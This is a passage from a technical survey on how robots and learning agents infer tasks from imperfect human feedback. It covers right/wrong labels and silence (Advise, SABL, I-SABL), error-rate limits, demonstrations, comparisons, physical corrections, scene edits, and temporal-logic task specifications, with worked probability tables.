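All three rival methods turned labels into numbers. Reward shaping added them to the game's reward. Action biasing added them to the agent's estimates only when it chose an action. Control sharing sometimes made the agent take the action with the best feedback. The table gives the total reward over 300 games, scaled so that 0 matches the same agent learning without a teacher and 1 is the maximum. The first number in each cell is for Pac-Man and the second for Frogger.

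| Simulated teacher | Advise | Action biasing | Control sharing | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always comments, always correct | 0.77 / 0.45 | 0.58 / 0.16 | 0.34 / 0.07 | 0.54 / 0.11 |
| Comments half the time, 80% correct | 0.13 / 0.22 | 0.25 / 0.09 | −0.18 / 0.01 | 0.17 / 0.05 |
| Comments 10% of the time, always correct | 0.21 / 0.16 | 0.16 / 0.04 | 0.01 / 0.02 | 0.14 / 0.03 |
| Always comments, 55% correct | −0.01 / 0.02 | −0.33 / 0.05 | −2.87 / −0.32 | −0.47 / 0.00 |

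(The table in *Policy Shaping* swaps the settings of the last two conditions. Its text and graphs show that the large losses belong to the teacher who was 55% correct.)

Action biasing beat Advise in Pac-Man when the teacher was moderately reliable. Advise had a clearer advantage in the last row, where the labels were nearly worthless. It gave those labels little weight, while all three rivals did worse in Pac-Man than an agent with no teacher.

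The comparison somewhat favours Advise, because Griffith and colleagues gave it the true value of C but tuned its rivals only for the perfect teacher. They therefore also tried other settings for action biasing. Large rewards worked well when the teacher was 80% correct, but in Pac-Man the best reward was zero when the teacher was 55% correct. So action biasing needed retuning whenever the teacher's reliability changed, and it had no parameter for that reliability.

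They also tested Advise with wrong values of C. When the teacher was actually 80% correct, assuming 55% made the feedback almost useless, while assuming 100% made learning faster than the true value did. The second result seems to contradict the earlier warning about taking feedback at face value, but Advise uses only Δ. As C approaches 1, its rule becomes a majority vote among the labels, so a later "right" can still cancel a mistaken "wrong". With an 80% correct teacher, the vote is wrong 20% of the time with one label per action, 10% with three and 6% with five. An agent that plays hundreds of games with frequent comments collects plenty of labels. Griffith and colleagues warn that the same overestimate can lead to a worse policy when feedback is rare.

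### Advise with human teachers

In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues repeated the test with 26 volunteers. Each watched five-minute videos of Pac-Man games and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. The researchers set C to 0.7 and gave the labels to a learning agent, which then played 1,000 games. On one board, the agent averaged 426 points without a teacher, 444 with a simulated teacher and 462 with the volunteers' labels. On the other, the averages were 354, 372 and 413.

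The simulated teacher did worse than the researchers had expected because it disapproved of every departure from a single winning strategy, including moves that would also have won. Human teachers accepted several good strategies. An error rate measured against one fixed policy can therefore make a human teacher's labels look worse than they are, and results with simulated teachers can err in either direction.

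The study doesn't show that people's labels generally fit the assumptions of Advise. In the dog-training experiment, Ho and colleagues sorted the 39 participants by their pattern of feedback. Seventeen rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones, much as Advise assumes. Another 17 rewarded the dog for being on the path even when it was walking away from the house. Advise would treat their praise as a sign that walking away was the best action. Only one person gave rewards that suit a reward-maximising learner, so it is still better to start by treating feedback as a comment on the action, but praise can mean that the action is allowed as well as that it is the best one.

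Cederborg and colleagues also note that the labels are not independent, since a person who misjudges an action once may well misjudge it again. Their volunteers stayed silent about 30% of the time, and the original version of Advise treats silence as uninformative.

### When silence counts as an answer

Dog trainers often give a treat for the right behaviour and do nothing after the wrong one. A dog that gets no treat can infer that it did something wrong. Strategy-aware Bayesian learning, or SABL, lets an agent make the same inference. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (2014) introduced SABL, and *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) gives the full account.

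Their teacher model has two steps. First the teacher judges whether the agent's action was correct, and gets this wrong with probability ε. Then the teacher decides whether to say anything. After an action that seems correct, the teacher stays silent with probability μ+ and otherwise approves. After one that seems incorrect, the teacher stays silent with probability μ− and otherwise disapproves. This gives three likelihoods for a correct action and three for an incorrect one:

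| Signal | If the action was correct | If the action was incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | (1 − ε)(1 − μ+) | ε(1 − μ+) |
| Disapproval | ε(1 − μ−) | (1 − ε)(1 − μ−) |
| Silence | (1 − ε)μ+ + εμ− | εμ+ + (1 − ε)μ− |

In the first row, the factor 1 − μ+ appears on both sides, so it cancels out of the likelihood ratio. As in Advise, approval multiplies the odds by (1 − ε)/ε and disapproval divides them by the same number, whatever the teacher's habits are. The two μ values affect only how silence is interpreted.

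Take a teacher who praises nearly every correct action and rarely comments on incorrect ones, with ε = 0.05, μ+ = 0.1 and μ− = 0.9. After a correct action, the probability of silence is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.14. After an incorrect one, it is 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.86. If the agent thought an action equally likely to be correct or incorrect, one silence lowers the probability that it was correct to 14%, and a second lowers it to under 3%. With other habits the same silence means something else:

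| Teacher's strategy | μ+ | μ− | After approval | After disapproval | After silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-focused | 0.1 | 0.9 | 95% | 5% | 14% |
| Balanced | 0.1 | 0.1 | 95% | 5% | 50% |
| Punishment-focused | 0.9 | 0.1 | 95% | 5% | 86% |

The last three columns give the probability that the action was correct, starting from 50%.

Loftin and colleagues studied these strategies with a game in which people trained a cartoon dog to chase rats. Every two seconds a rat appeared at one of 12 points around the screen, the dog ran towards one of the four sides, and the person could reward it, punish it or do nothing. They classed a session as reward-focused if the person gave feedback on more than half of the correct actions and less than half of the incorrect ones, and defined the other strategies in the same way. Of 227 sessions with volunteers, 125 were reward-focused, 93 balanced,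 6 punishment-focused and 3 inactive, with feedback on less than half of the correct actions and less than half of the incorrect ones.

Reward-focused sessions were common partly because many of the volunteers came from online groups about dog training. Among paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who had no such connection, 446 of 519 sessions were balanced and 59 were reward-focused. Punishment-focused teachers were rare in both groups. The volunteers gave the wrong explicit signal about 8.5% of the time, compared with about 3.4% for the Mechanical Turk workers in one of the studies. One volunteer admitted to "hitting the wrong buttons" at first.

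The first experiment with volunteers compared SABL with two algorithms that averaged numerical rewards. One ignored silence and the other counted it as a reward of 0. The dog learned the correct response to all 12 positions in 53% of sessions with SABL, and in 17% and 19% with the other two.

This gap is not evidence about the value of silence, though, because SABL ran with μ+ equal to μ−, and with that setting it ignores silence too. Part of SABL's advantage may come from counting only the last signal a person gave for each action, which let people correct a mistake immediately. The averaging algorithms added up every signal.

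### Working out the teacher's strategy

An agent that assumes the wrong teaching strategy can do worse than one that ignores silence. Loftin and colleagues showed this with simulated teachers in a grid world with 192 candidate tasks, using the same ε and μ values as the examples above. With a reward-focused teacher, SABL needed 65 steps on average to identify the task if it assumed the right strategy, and 153 if it assumed a balanced one. If it assumed a punishment-focused strategy, it took the silence after each wrong move as approval and failed in most runs.

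Inferring-SABL, or I-SABL, isn't given the teacher's strategy. It infers the strategy from whether the teacher's silences follow correct or incorrect actions, using situations where explicit feedback has already made the correct action fairly clear. Suppose a reward-focused and a punishment-focused teacher are considered equally likely at first, and the teacher says nothing after an action that was almost certainly wrong. That silence has probability 0.86 with the first teacher and 0.14 with the second, so the probability that the teacher is reward-focused rises to 86%. If silence then follows an action about which there is no other information, the probability that the action was correct falls from 50% to 24%. It would have fallen to 14% if the strategy had been known.

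In the game with the dog, μ+ and μ− can each take any value from 0 to 1. I-SABL uses expectation maximization, a standard method for problems with hidden quantities. It begins with a guess at the correct policy, works out how well each pair of μ values would explain the record under that guess, uses the result to improve the policy, and repeats until the policy stops changing. In each situation it picks the action with the highest value of

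α × (approvals − disapprovals) + β × silences

The first bracket is the Δ of Advise. The weight α is positive whenever ε is below one half. The weight β is positive if the teacher's silence tends to follow correct actions and negative if it tends to follow incorrect ones. For the reward-focused teacher in the example, once the agent is sure of the strategy, one silence counts for about 0.6 of a disapproval, so two silences outweigh one approval.

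With the simulated reward-focused teacher, I-SABL needed 69 steps, nearly as few as SABL with the correct strategy. With a punishment-focused teacher, it needed 76 steps but only 15 explicit signals, because such a teacher gives fewer of them as the agent improves. In the second experiment with volunteers, the dog learned all 12 responses in 50% of sessions with I-SABL and 23% with SABL. This result is the better evidence that silence is useful, since both algorithms treat explicit signals alike. But reward-focused teaching was especially common among these volunteers, and the gain would probably be smaller with teachers like those on Mechanical Turk, who were silent less often.

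I-SABL also assumes that the trainer's strategy stays the same during a lesson. This was true of about 85% of sessions in the first experiment. The most common change was from a reward-focused strategy to a balanced one, perhaps because people began to single out the remaining errors once the dog was mostly right. One volunteer described rewarding correct actions only occasionally after the dog had improved. Silence after a correct action then becomes more common, and an agent still relying on feedback from early in the lesson would interpret it as disapproval.

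Cederborg and colleagues found that a Pac-Man agent learned best when it counted every silence as "good", the opposite of what silence means to a dog trainer. This was true even with labels from the half of the volunteers who were told that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better.

People may tend to stay silent when things are going acceptably, but Cederborg and colleagues also checked another possible explanation for the result. The videos showed games played by the experimenters, so the actions were better than random. An agent that received "good" for every action in the videos, with no human labels, did significantly better than one that received "bad" for every action. In that setting, treating silence as "good" helps partly because it steers the agent towards a competent player's moves, whatever the teacher meant by the silence. The two studies can both be right,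 and an agent with a fixed rule for silence would have gone wrong in one of them.

### The limit at an error rate of one half

All these methods need explicit signals that are right more often than they are wrong. *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* shows how learning slows as the share of wrong signals rises. A simulated teacher commented on every step of two tasks, sorting objects and navigating a maze. The table gives the number of steps that were enough to learn the task from labels alone in 99% of 1,000 training sessions.

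| Wrong labels | Object sorting | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 503 | 393 |
| 10% | 892 | 871 |
| 30% | 4,065 | 5,681 |
| 50% | did not converge | did not converge |

The slowdown is close to what Bayes' rule would suggest, although the learner in these tests did not use it. If ε is the teacher's error rate, one label shifts the log odds towards the truth by (1 − 2ε) × log((1 − ε)/ε) on average. A label from a teacher with 30% errors therefore carries about a fifth as much evidence as one from a teacher with 10%. The simulated robot needed 4.6 times as many steps in one task and 6.5 times as many in the other. By the same formula, a learner would need almost 90 times as many labels at 45% errors as at 10%, which is more than any human teacher would supply.

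Hand gestures that indicated the next action made learning much faster at every error rate below one half, but with half the labels wrong, 997 of 1,000 maze sessions still failed. The researchers also tried the system on a real robot, with the first author as the teacher, but did not test the effect of wrong labels there.

Labels carry no information when exactly half of them are wrong. When more than half are wrong, they become informative again, but only to an agent that knows to reverse them. Advise with C = 0.2, for example, would correctly take "right" to mean "wrong". An agent that assumes most labels are correct will learn the opposite of what the teacher wants, and more feedback will make it more confident in that mistake.

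One half is the limit only if the teacher is equally likely to err on good and bad actions. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the general condition for language models that learn from noisy right-or-wrong rewards. It depends on the probability of approving a good answer minus the probability of approving a bad one. The model improves if this difference is positive, drifts if it is zero, and gets worse if it is negative. Experiments with a small model that wrote Python code showed the same boundary, and when the difference was positive, noise mainly slowed learning.

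An agent can still learn from a generous teacher who approves 95% of good actions and 60% of bad ones. Most bad actions get the wrong label, but good actions are still approved more often, by 35 percentage points. The agent should give this teacher's disapproval more weight than their approval, because approval multiplies the odds that an action is good by only 1.6 (0.95/0.60), while disapproval divides them by 8 (0.40/0.05). Advise and SABL use a single error rate for both kinds of mistake, so they would give the two signals equal weight.

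The limit also applies to each action separately, so feedback that meets it on average can still violate it for some actions. A teacher who is right 90% of the time overall may reject one particular correct move every time, and the agent will then learn that move wrongly however well it learns the rest. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found similarly concentrated errors in automatic tests of code. The tests were informative enough on average for training to work in all three families of language model studied, but nearly half of the reward they gave by mistake went to programs with real bugs, mostly on a predictable subset of tasks.

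## What can be inferred from imperfect demonstrations, comparisons and corrections?

A demonstration, a comparison of two performances or a push that moves the arm onto another path gives the robot much more information than a "right" or "wrong" about a single action. Some of that information is unintended, such as the tilt of the mug when a person pushes the coffee robot's arm down. The probability of a particular demonstration, comparison or correction under each candidate task depends heavily on what else the person could have done.

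### One formula for three signals

Jeon and colleagues call all three signals reward-rational choices, meaning that the person fairly reliably picks the option with the highest reward. In the Boltzmann choice model, the probability of a choice depends on its reward relative to the rewards of all the other options, so the signals differ only in their sets of options. The set for a comparison contains two trajectories, and the set for a demonstration contains every trajectory the person could have shown. For a correction, the set contains all the ways of bending the robot's planned path or, in a simpler version, only the planned path and the path after the person's push.

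A choice is informative only about features that differ between the options. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated robot crossing a room with a rug. The robot doesn't know how much the person cares about keeping it off the rug, keeping the rug clean, or getting it to the goal. If the person compares two paths that both reach the goal and prefers the one around the rug, the robot learns about the rug but nothing about the goal. A demonstration of the same path is also informative about the goal, because the person could have shown a path that never got there. The robot learns about the rug and the dirt from a correction, but not about the goal, since every bent version of the planned path ends in the same place.

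The robot can combine different signals by multiplying their likelihoods, each with its own β, if the signals are independent given the reward function. A person could demonstrate a task, correct the robot's attempt and later switch it off, and all three signals would update the same belief. Mehta and Losey start from this product in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), but point out that it usually relies on features chosen in advance. A factory robot that has never assembled a chair may have no feature for the angle of a chair leg. They therefore trained a group of neural networks to score the person's input above slightly altered versions of it. In simulations and a user study, this method learned tasks more accurately than earlier ones, especially tasks that the robot's designers had not anticipated.

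### When people cannot show what they mean

Most methods that learn from demonstrations assume that the person could have shown any trajectory the robot can perform. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, give an example in which this assumption leads to a wrong inference. A person steering an assistive arm with a joystick wants it to carry coffee without spilling, but the controls are so awkward that their best attempt spills 75% of it. If the robot's learning method assumes they could have spilled nothing, it will infer that they wanted to spill the coffee.

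An example with invented numbers shows the size of the effect. Suppose two candidate tasks are equally likely beforehand. The first rewards the share of coffee that stays in the cup, and the second rewards the share that spills. The person intends the first task but spills 75% of the coffee. The table gives the probability of the first task after this spill, with β = 4.

| Options the robot thinks the person had | After one demonstration | After three |
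|---|---|---|
| Spill 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% | 12% | 0.2% |
| Spill 75% or 100% | 73% | 95% |

With the wider set of options, practice makes matters worse, because each clumsy demonstration adds to the evidence for spilling.

Robots will always be somewhat wrong about which options a person could have chosen, so Jonnavittula and Losey asked which error is safer. They proved that if the person always picks the best option available, a robot that overestimates the person's abilities can become certain of the wrong reward function, while one that underestimates them will at worst learn nothing. A demonstration that is the best of everything the person could do is also the best of any smaller set that contains it, so a robot that underestimates the person never rules out the intended task.

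The robot cannot wait to see the worst a person might do, because people who are trying to teach well rarely do it. If someone can either tilt the mug or turn it over completely, and β is 5, the chance that they turn it over at least once in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%.

Jonnavittula and Losey's robot instead generates the alternatives from what the person did. It adds small random deviations to the person's path, and it also computes a similar path that needs fewer joystick commands and another in which the commands change less. In the coffee task, most of these alternatives spill more than the person did, which suggests that the person was trying not to spill.

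In the test, 10 students used a two-axis joystick to steer a robot arm with seven joints. Each of the three tasks was designed to make good demonstrations difficult. In one, the arm had to rotate around an obstruction to reach a waste bin, but the joystick could only change the gripper's position. In another, the computer added random movements while the students tried to stack a marker. In the third, a coffee task, the cup tilted whenever the arm moved across the table. The students gave three to five demonstrations of each task, and three methods learned from them.

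The method that assumed people could demonstrate any behaviour reproduced their failures. A second method compared the demonstrations only with randomly disturbed versions and couldn't recover what the students intended. The full method estimated the reward function more accurately than either and produced nearly optimal behaviour. The students also rated it significantly higher. However, the researchers had designed the tasks so that nobody could perform them properly, which is the situation the method is meant for. The study doesn't show how well it would work with a skilled teacher, whose demonstrations can be taken more literally. The rules for generating alternatives also have settings that may need tuning for each environment.

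### Learning reward weights from comparisons

Comparisons ask less of the person, who only has to watch two trajectories and pick one. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, each answer updates the belief in every candidate set of weights w:

new belief in w ∝ old belief in w × 1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap))

Here the gap is the reward of the chosen trajectory minus that of the other one, calculated with the weights w.

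Suppose the coffee robot considers three possibilities: the person cares only about keeping the mug low, only about keeping it level, or about both equally. It shows one trajectory that is low but tilted and another that is level but high. With β = 1 and gaps of 2, −2 and 0, the belief changes as follows if the person first picks the low trajectory and then, asked again, picks the level one:

| What the person cares about | Before | After "low" | After "low", then "level" |
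|---|---|---|---|
| Only low | 33% | 59% | 23% |
| Only level | 33% | 8% | 23% |
| Both equally | 33% | 33% | 54% |

The robot still learns from the two contradictory answers. A person with a strong preference would probably have answered the same way twice, so the contradiction is evidence that the two trajectories are about equally good.

### Choosing questions that people can answer

A robot that chooses its own comparisons can look for the most useful one. The standard measure is expected information gain, the average reduction in the entropy of the belief. It also equals

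entropy of the answer − average entropy of the answer if the task were known

The first term measures how uncertain the robot is about what the person will say. The second measures how uncertain the answer would remain even if the robot knew the task, because the person finds the question hard. Subtracting the second term matters when questions differ in difficulty. Suppose two candidate tasks are equally likely and disagree about which of two trajectories is better. The gap in reward is 0.1 under either task in one question and 3 in another. The robot expects each answer with probability 50% in both questions, so the first term is 1 bit for both. But with β = 1, the person would answer correctly only 52% of the time in the first question and 95% in the second. The expected gains are about 0.002 and 0.72 bits, so the easier question is expected to provide about 400 times as much information.

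*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) used information gain because earlier methods looked for questions whose answers the robot was most uncertain about, without considering how hard those questions were for the person. In the extreme case, such a method might ask someone to compare a trajectory with itself. In the paper's simulations and user study, information gain produced easier questions and faster learning. The robot can also stop asking when the expected gain is too small to justify another question. But the robot judges how easy a question is using its model of the teacher, so if β is too high, it will overestimate people's ability to distinguish similar trajectories.

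Jeon and colleagues used the same calculation to choose between types of feedback. In their test environments, demonstrations were the best choice at first, when the robot knew little, and comparisons were better later, for fine-tuning. Two earlier systems had used that order, which their designers set by hand.

### People who contradict their own rules

A good question should also affect what the robot does. In *Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2019) studied robots that carry material around a factory. The user draws traffic rules on a map, such as one-way roads, speed limits and areas to avoid, and the robot has to learn how strictly each rule applies. It gives each rule a weight measured in time. In the simplest case, a weight of 30 seconds means the user would accept breaking the rule to save more than 30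 seconds.

Many weights lead to the same route. If a shortcut through a restricted area saves only 20 seconds, the best route is the same whether the rule is worth 40 seconds or 50. Wilde and colleagues therefore group all the weights that share a best route and keep one probability for each group. They write p for the user's assumed accuracy, which is 1 − ε in the notation used so far. When the user prefers one route to another, the robot multiplies a group's probability by p if its weights agree with the answer, by 1 − p if they disagree, and by one half if some agree and others disagree. It then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

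A wrong answer therefore makes the true group less likely without eliminating it. Wilde and colleagues proved that the belief converges on the right route if p is above one half and the robot keeps asking informative questions. In simulations with rules drawn by real users, they compared questions chosen to distinguish between routes with questions chosen to narrow the range of plausible weights. The simulated user was right about 90% of the time and erred more often on close calls. Within 30 questions, the first method found the right route in 70% of trials and the second in 40%. When the user instead erred at random 20% of the time, the success rates were 42% and 20%. Overestimating or underestimating the user's accuracy by 0.1 made little difference.

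In *Improving user specifications for robot behavior through active preference learning*, Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues (2020) recruited 31 participants to find out how real people respond. Each drew rules for a simulated factory, 21 on average, and then made up to 20 choices between two routes. The screen showed how long each route took and which rules it broke. All but one participant accepted at least one route that departed from their original specification, and on average people chose the alternative 44% of the time. With the original rules, the robot's journeys took 81% longer than without any rules. After the choices, they took 55% longer, a 14% reduction in journey time.

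The result shows that people often write stricter rules than they want. It is weaker evidence that the robot learned the right weights, because the learning process began with every rule at its strictest and could only relax them. The process also tended to offer alternatives that saved a lot of time, so faster journeys were likely once people accepted some of them.

The study also used an older learning method that treated every answer as correct. Four of the 31 people gave answers about different journeys that no single set of weights could satisfy. Others may have made mistakes that did not produce a contradiction. The probabilistic method is designed for users who make mistakes, but Wilde and colleagues had tested it only in simulation. They kept the older, simpler method because it learns quickly, and a limit of 20 questions leaves little room for repetition.

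Some participants were frustrated by having to choose between two bad routes. Others rejected a route that broke both a minor and a major rule, although they would have accepted one that broke only the minor rule. The robot could not infer from the rejection which rule was the problem. Letting people change the route directly avoids some of this difficulty.

### How a push becomes evidence

When someone pushes a robot arm, the robot senses a displacement at one moment, but a reward function scores a whole trajectory. The robot therefore looks for the path that passes through the new point, keeps the original start and end, and otherwise stays as close as possible to the planned path. Jeon and colleagues describe a measure of closeness that links neighbouring points, so the whole path bends smoothly. If the robot measured closeness point by point, only the point the person pushed would move,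 leaving a spike in the path.

They credit Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues with the proposal, in 2017, to use the bent path as evidence about the reward function. The robot compares its features with those of the original plan and adjusts its weights:

new weights = old weights + step size × (features of the bent path − features of the planned path)

If a person's push lowers the mug, for example, the robot gives more weight to keeping it low. It then replans the rest of the movement with the new weights and keeps them for the next task. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) notes that under shared control, the person can redirect the arm for a moment, but the robot's later behaviour doesn't change.

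The approximate update is fast enough to run during the movement. It replaces the full belief with a single best estimate, so the robot has no measure of its own certainty. An accidental push changes the weights, and the change lasts until the person pushes the robot back.

Unintended side effects are a more common problem. If a push makes the path lower by 0.3 units and less level by 0.1, the formula also reduces the weight on keeping the mug level. The person then has to correct the tilt later, perhaps with another clumsy push. Losey and colleagues restrict the update to reduce these side effects. In one version, the robot changes only the weight of the feature that the push affected most, which here is the height. Someone who wants to change two features must then push twice.

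In user studies with a seven-jointed robot arm, people spent less time and effort correcting the learning robot than a conventional one that treated pushes as disturbances. The learning robot's movements also came closer to the specified task, and people felt that it understood them better. Because the conventional robot learned nothing from pushes, the comparison shows that pushes are informative, but not that this update is the best way to use them.

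### When people decide to step in

The formula uses the shape of a correction but not its timing. A person who lets the arm travel most of the way before intervening presumably found the first part acceptable. In February 2026, Wang and colleagues tested whether the timing of corrections helps a robot infer the goal. They used recordings of 120 people supervising the shape-sorting arm, with 3,585 corrections in total. The participants believed the robot was learning from them, but it was following prepared paths, some of which led to the wrong hole or slightly missed the right one.

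One model used only the timing. It relied on the neural network described earlier, which predicts when a person will step in for each candidate goal. A second model used only where the person grasped the gripper and how they first moved it. From these it predicted where they would let go, and then how likely that point was for each goal. A third combined the two:

P(goal | timing, movement) ∝ P(timing | goal)^0.8 × P(movement | goal)^0.2

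The researchers set the exponents to 0.8 and 0.2 because these values worked best in a preliminary test on the same data. Under plain Bayes' rule, both would be 1.

For corrections that began in the first 90% of the planned movement, the combined model located the goal more accurately than the other two. When the researchers included corrections from the last 10%, the combined model did worse than the model without timing. By then the gripper is usually close to the goal, so its position already indicates where the goal is. Timing also did not improve the estimate once the robot had the position where the person released the gripper.

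Most corrections in these data came late. A later analysis found that only 876 began in the first 90% of the movement. Timing therefore helped with roughly a quarter of the corrections, and only before they were complete. A robot could still use an early guess based on timing to assist the person through the rest of the movement, but nobody has yet tested this on a robot in operation.

The recordings are also evidence against the common assumption that people intervene when the robot's path becomes inefficient, with a probability that follows the Boltzmann formula. A model that used seven properties of the movement, including its direction and smoothness, predicted interventions better than one that used efficiency alone. For corrections in the first 90% of the movement, predictions improved when the researchers removed the distance to the goal from the model. At that stage, people seem to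 react more to how the robot is moving than to how far it still has to go.

### Preferences before and after the correction

In November 2026, Wang and Fitzgerald used those 876 early corrections to extract preferences from the movement before and after each intervention. They assumed only that the person's path was better than the one the robot was about to take, not that it was an ideal demonstration. Even a clumsy correction can meet this assumption.

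They tried comparing the whole corrected path with the whole plan, and comparing the two at 30 matching points. They also tested two ideas about how people judge the robot's behaviour before intervening. In one, the behaviour gets steadily worse until the person steps in, so each moment is preferable to the next. In the other, it improves up to a peak and then deteriorates. In each case, a neural network learned to assign values that agreed with the preferences.

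The researchers then used the values to infer the goal and to forecast how soon the person would intervene. They scored the goal inference by KL divergence, which is zero when the inferred probabilities match the target exactly, and the forecast by its average error in seconds.

| Assumed preference | Goal inference (KL divergence) | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected path over planned path, as wholes | 0.703 | 1.12 s |
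| Corrected path over planned path, at 30 points | 0.073 | 1.18 s |
| Each moment before the intervention over the next | 0.159 | 0.94 s |
| Improvement up to a peak, then decline | 0.239 | 1.11 s |

Comparing the paths point by point found the goal far better than comparing them as wholes. The steady decline predicted the intervention best. A combination of these two methods did well on both measures, although it was not significantly better than the stronger single method on either. It also worked about as well for people whose corrections were not in the training data, so the network was not merely learning individual habits.

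The low divergence doesn't show that the robot could infer a new kind of goal from a few corrections. During training, the researchers gave the network the true goals and adjusted it to reproduce them, and the test corrections came from the same board and the same kind of task. The researchers also never used the values to control a robot, so whether doing so would reduce the number of corrections people have to make is untested.

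### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

Even a perfectly executed push can be ambiguous. When a person pushes a robot's arm away from a laptop, they also change the arm's posture, its distance from the table edge and the length of its path. They also move it away from any cup next to the laptop. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, October 2026) proposes letting people correct the scene instead of the movement. The robot repeats exactly the same movement, and the person rearranges the objects until that movement is acceptable.

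The person's choice set now consists of scenes instead of paths. All the scenes contain the same robot movement, so the choice cannot reflect a preference about posture or path length. If the person moves only the laptop, the robot's distance from the cup also stays the same, which leaves the laptop as the explanation for the choice.

FERRET learns from a sequence of positions ordered from bad to good, for example as a laptop moves out from under a robot arm. One version represents each object by its position relative to the gripper. Moving the laptop 20 centimetres to the left therefore changes its relative position in the same way as moving the gripper 20 centimetres to the right, but leaves the relative positions of the other objects unchanged. Two other versions use a network to infer the relations between objects.

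Ngui and colleagues tested these versions and an earlier method in three simulated scenarios, with five training runs for each amount of data. When the laptop was the only object to avoid, all the methods eventually learned this from movements of the arm. When a harmless cup stood beside the laptop, none of them could learn this, and they avoided the area where both objects had originally stood. When the laptop was moved in the training examples instead, the version based on relative positions learned to avoid the laptop itself. The two network versions also marked a much wider area than necessary as bad, and the earlier method could not link the preference to the laptop.

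In the third scenario, the robot had to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup. The researchers moved the arm again and added examples with a closed cup, in which every position was equally good. The earlier method had no information about the cup, so it treated both cases alike. The new versions could distinguish them, and the network versions made almost no errors with the closed cup.

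The researchers produced all the examples themselves, so the results show what a robot could learn from clean edits. A person tidying a real table might move the cup along with the laptop, which would make the edit ambiguous again. Ngui and colleagues plan a user study of how people choose between correcting the robot and correcting the scene.

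## How are tasks with several steps and ordering rules learned?

An instruction such as "set the table, put the plate down before the bowl, and never touch the glass" specifies how to reach the final state as well as the state itself. A table set in the wrong order looks the same as one set in the right order, so a reward function that scores each state separately cannot distinguish them. Researchers therefore often write such tasks as logical formulas.

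### Three operators for time

The usual language for these formulas is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977. It adds operators for time to "and", "or" and "not". Three of them are enough for the table:

- F p, "eventually p": p is true at some point.
- G p, "always p": p is true at every point.
- p U q, "p until q": q becomes true at some point, and p is true at every point before that.

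The instruction becomes

G ¬glass ∧ F bowl ∧ (¬bowl U plate)

where ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and "glass" is true whenever the robot is touching the glass. The last clause rules out the bowl until the plate is down. It also requires the plate to arrive at some point, so the formula needs no separate clause for that.

| What the robot does | Never touches the glass | Places the bowl | Plate before bowl | Formula satisfied |
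|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, bowl | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Bowl, plate | yes | yes | no | no |
| Plate, touches the glass, bowl | no | yes | yes | no |
| Plate only | yes | no | yes | no |

The first three executions end with the same objects on the table, but only one of them is correct.

### From demonstrations to a belief over formulas

Ankit Shah, Julie Shah and their co-authors developed a way to assign probabilities to such formulas. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) considers only formulas that use "and" to join three kinds of clause: conditions that must always hold, steps that must eventually happen, and pairs of steps that must happen in a certain order. Someone has to specify in advance which events the robot tracks, such as whether each object is in place.

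The hypothesis space is still very large, with more than 20 million formulas (2 × 2⁸ × 8!) for eight objects to place, one thing to avoid and a single fixed sequence for all the objects. Shah and colleagues define the prior with a program that generates random formulas. It includes each possible "always" or "eventually" clause with probability 0.8. For the ordering rules, one version of the program shuffles the steps and cuts the sequence into separate chains, with no rule about the order between chains. Another arranges the steps in trees and tends to produce longer chains. The robot then estimates its belief from 10,000 samples, using a random walk that visits formulas in proportion to their probability.

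The simplest likelihood assigns probability 1 − ε to a demonstration that satisfies the formula and ε to one that does not. But a formula that is too permissive fits correct demonstrations as well as the true formula does. For example, every correct demonstration satisfies "place the objects in any order", even if the true formula requires a particular order.

The main version therefore favours stricter formulas. The N clauses of a formula can be true or false in 2^N combinations, only one of which satisfies the formula. Shah and colleagues treat these combinations as equally likely, so the probability of satisfying all N clauses by chance is 1 in 2^N. They make the likelihood of a demonstration proportional to 2^N if it satisfies the formula and to ε if it violates it. If a demonstration satisfies two formulas, each extra clause in the stricter one doubles that formula's odds. In a simulated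 task with four places to visit in a fixed order, this version inferred the complete formula better than the simple version did.

### What one wrong mark does

In *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020), the robot also performs the task, and the teacher marks each execution as acceptable or unacceptable. An acceptable execution is treated like a demonstration. After an unacceptable execution, a formula's likelihood is proportional to 2^N/(2^N − 1), which is close to 1, if the execution violates the formula, and to ε if the execution satisfies it.

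The paper assumes that the teacher's marks are perfect, but any ε above zero allows for mistakes. Suppose only two formulas are possible. The strict one is the three-clause formula above, and the loose one drops the rule about the plate. The teacher has the strict formula in mind and gives two demonstrations, both with the plate first. The robot then performs three executions with the bowl first to find out whether that is allowed. The table shows the robot's belief in the strict formula when the teacher correctly rejects all three, and when the teacher accepts the first by mistake.

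| | No mistake, ε = 1/4 | First mark wrong, ε = 1/4 | First mark wrong, ε = 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| After two demonstrations | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| After the first mark | 95% | 20% | 0.1% |
| After the second | 99% | 53% | 53% |
| After the third | 99.7% | 84% | 99.9% |

When ε is 1/4, the wrong acceptance divides the odds on the strict formula by 16, but each correct rejection multiplies them by only 4.6. A rejection is weaker evidence because an execution can violate a formula in many ways.

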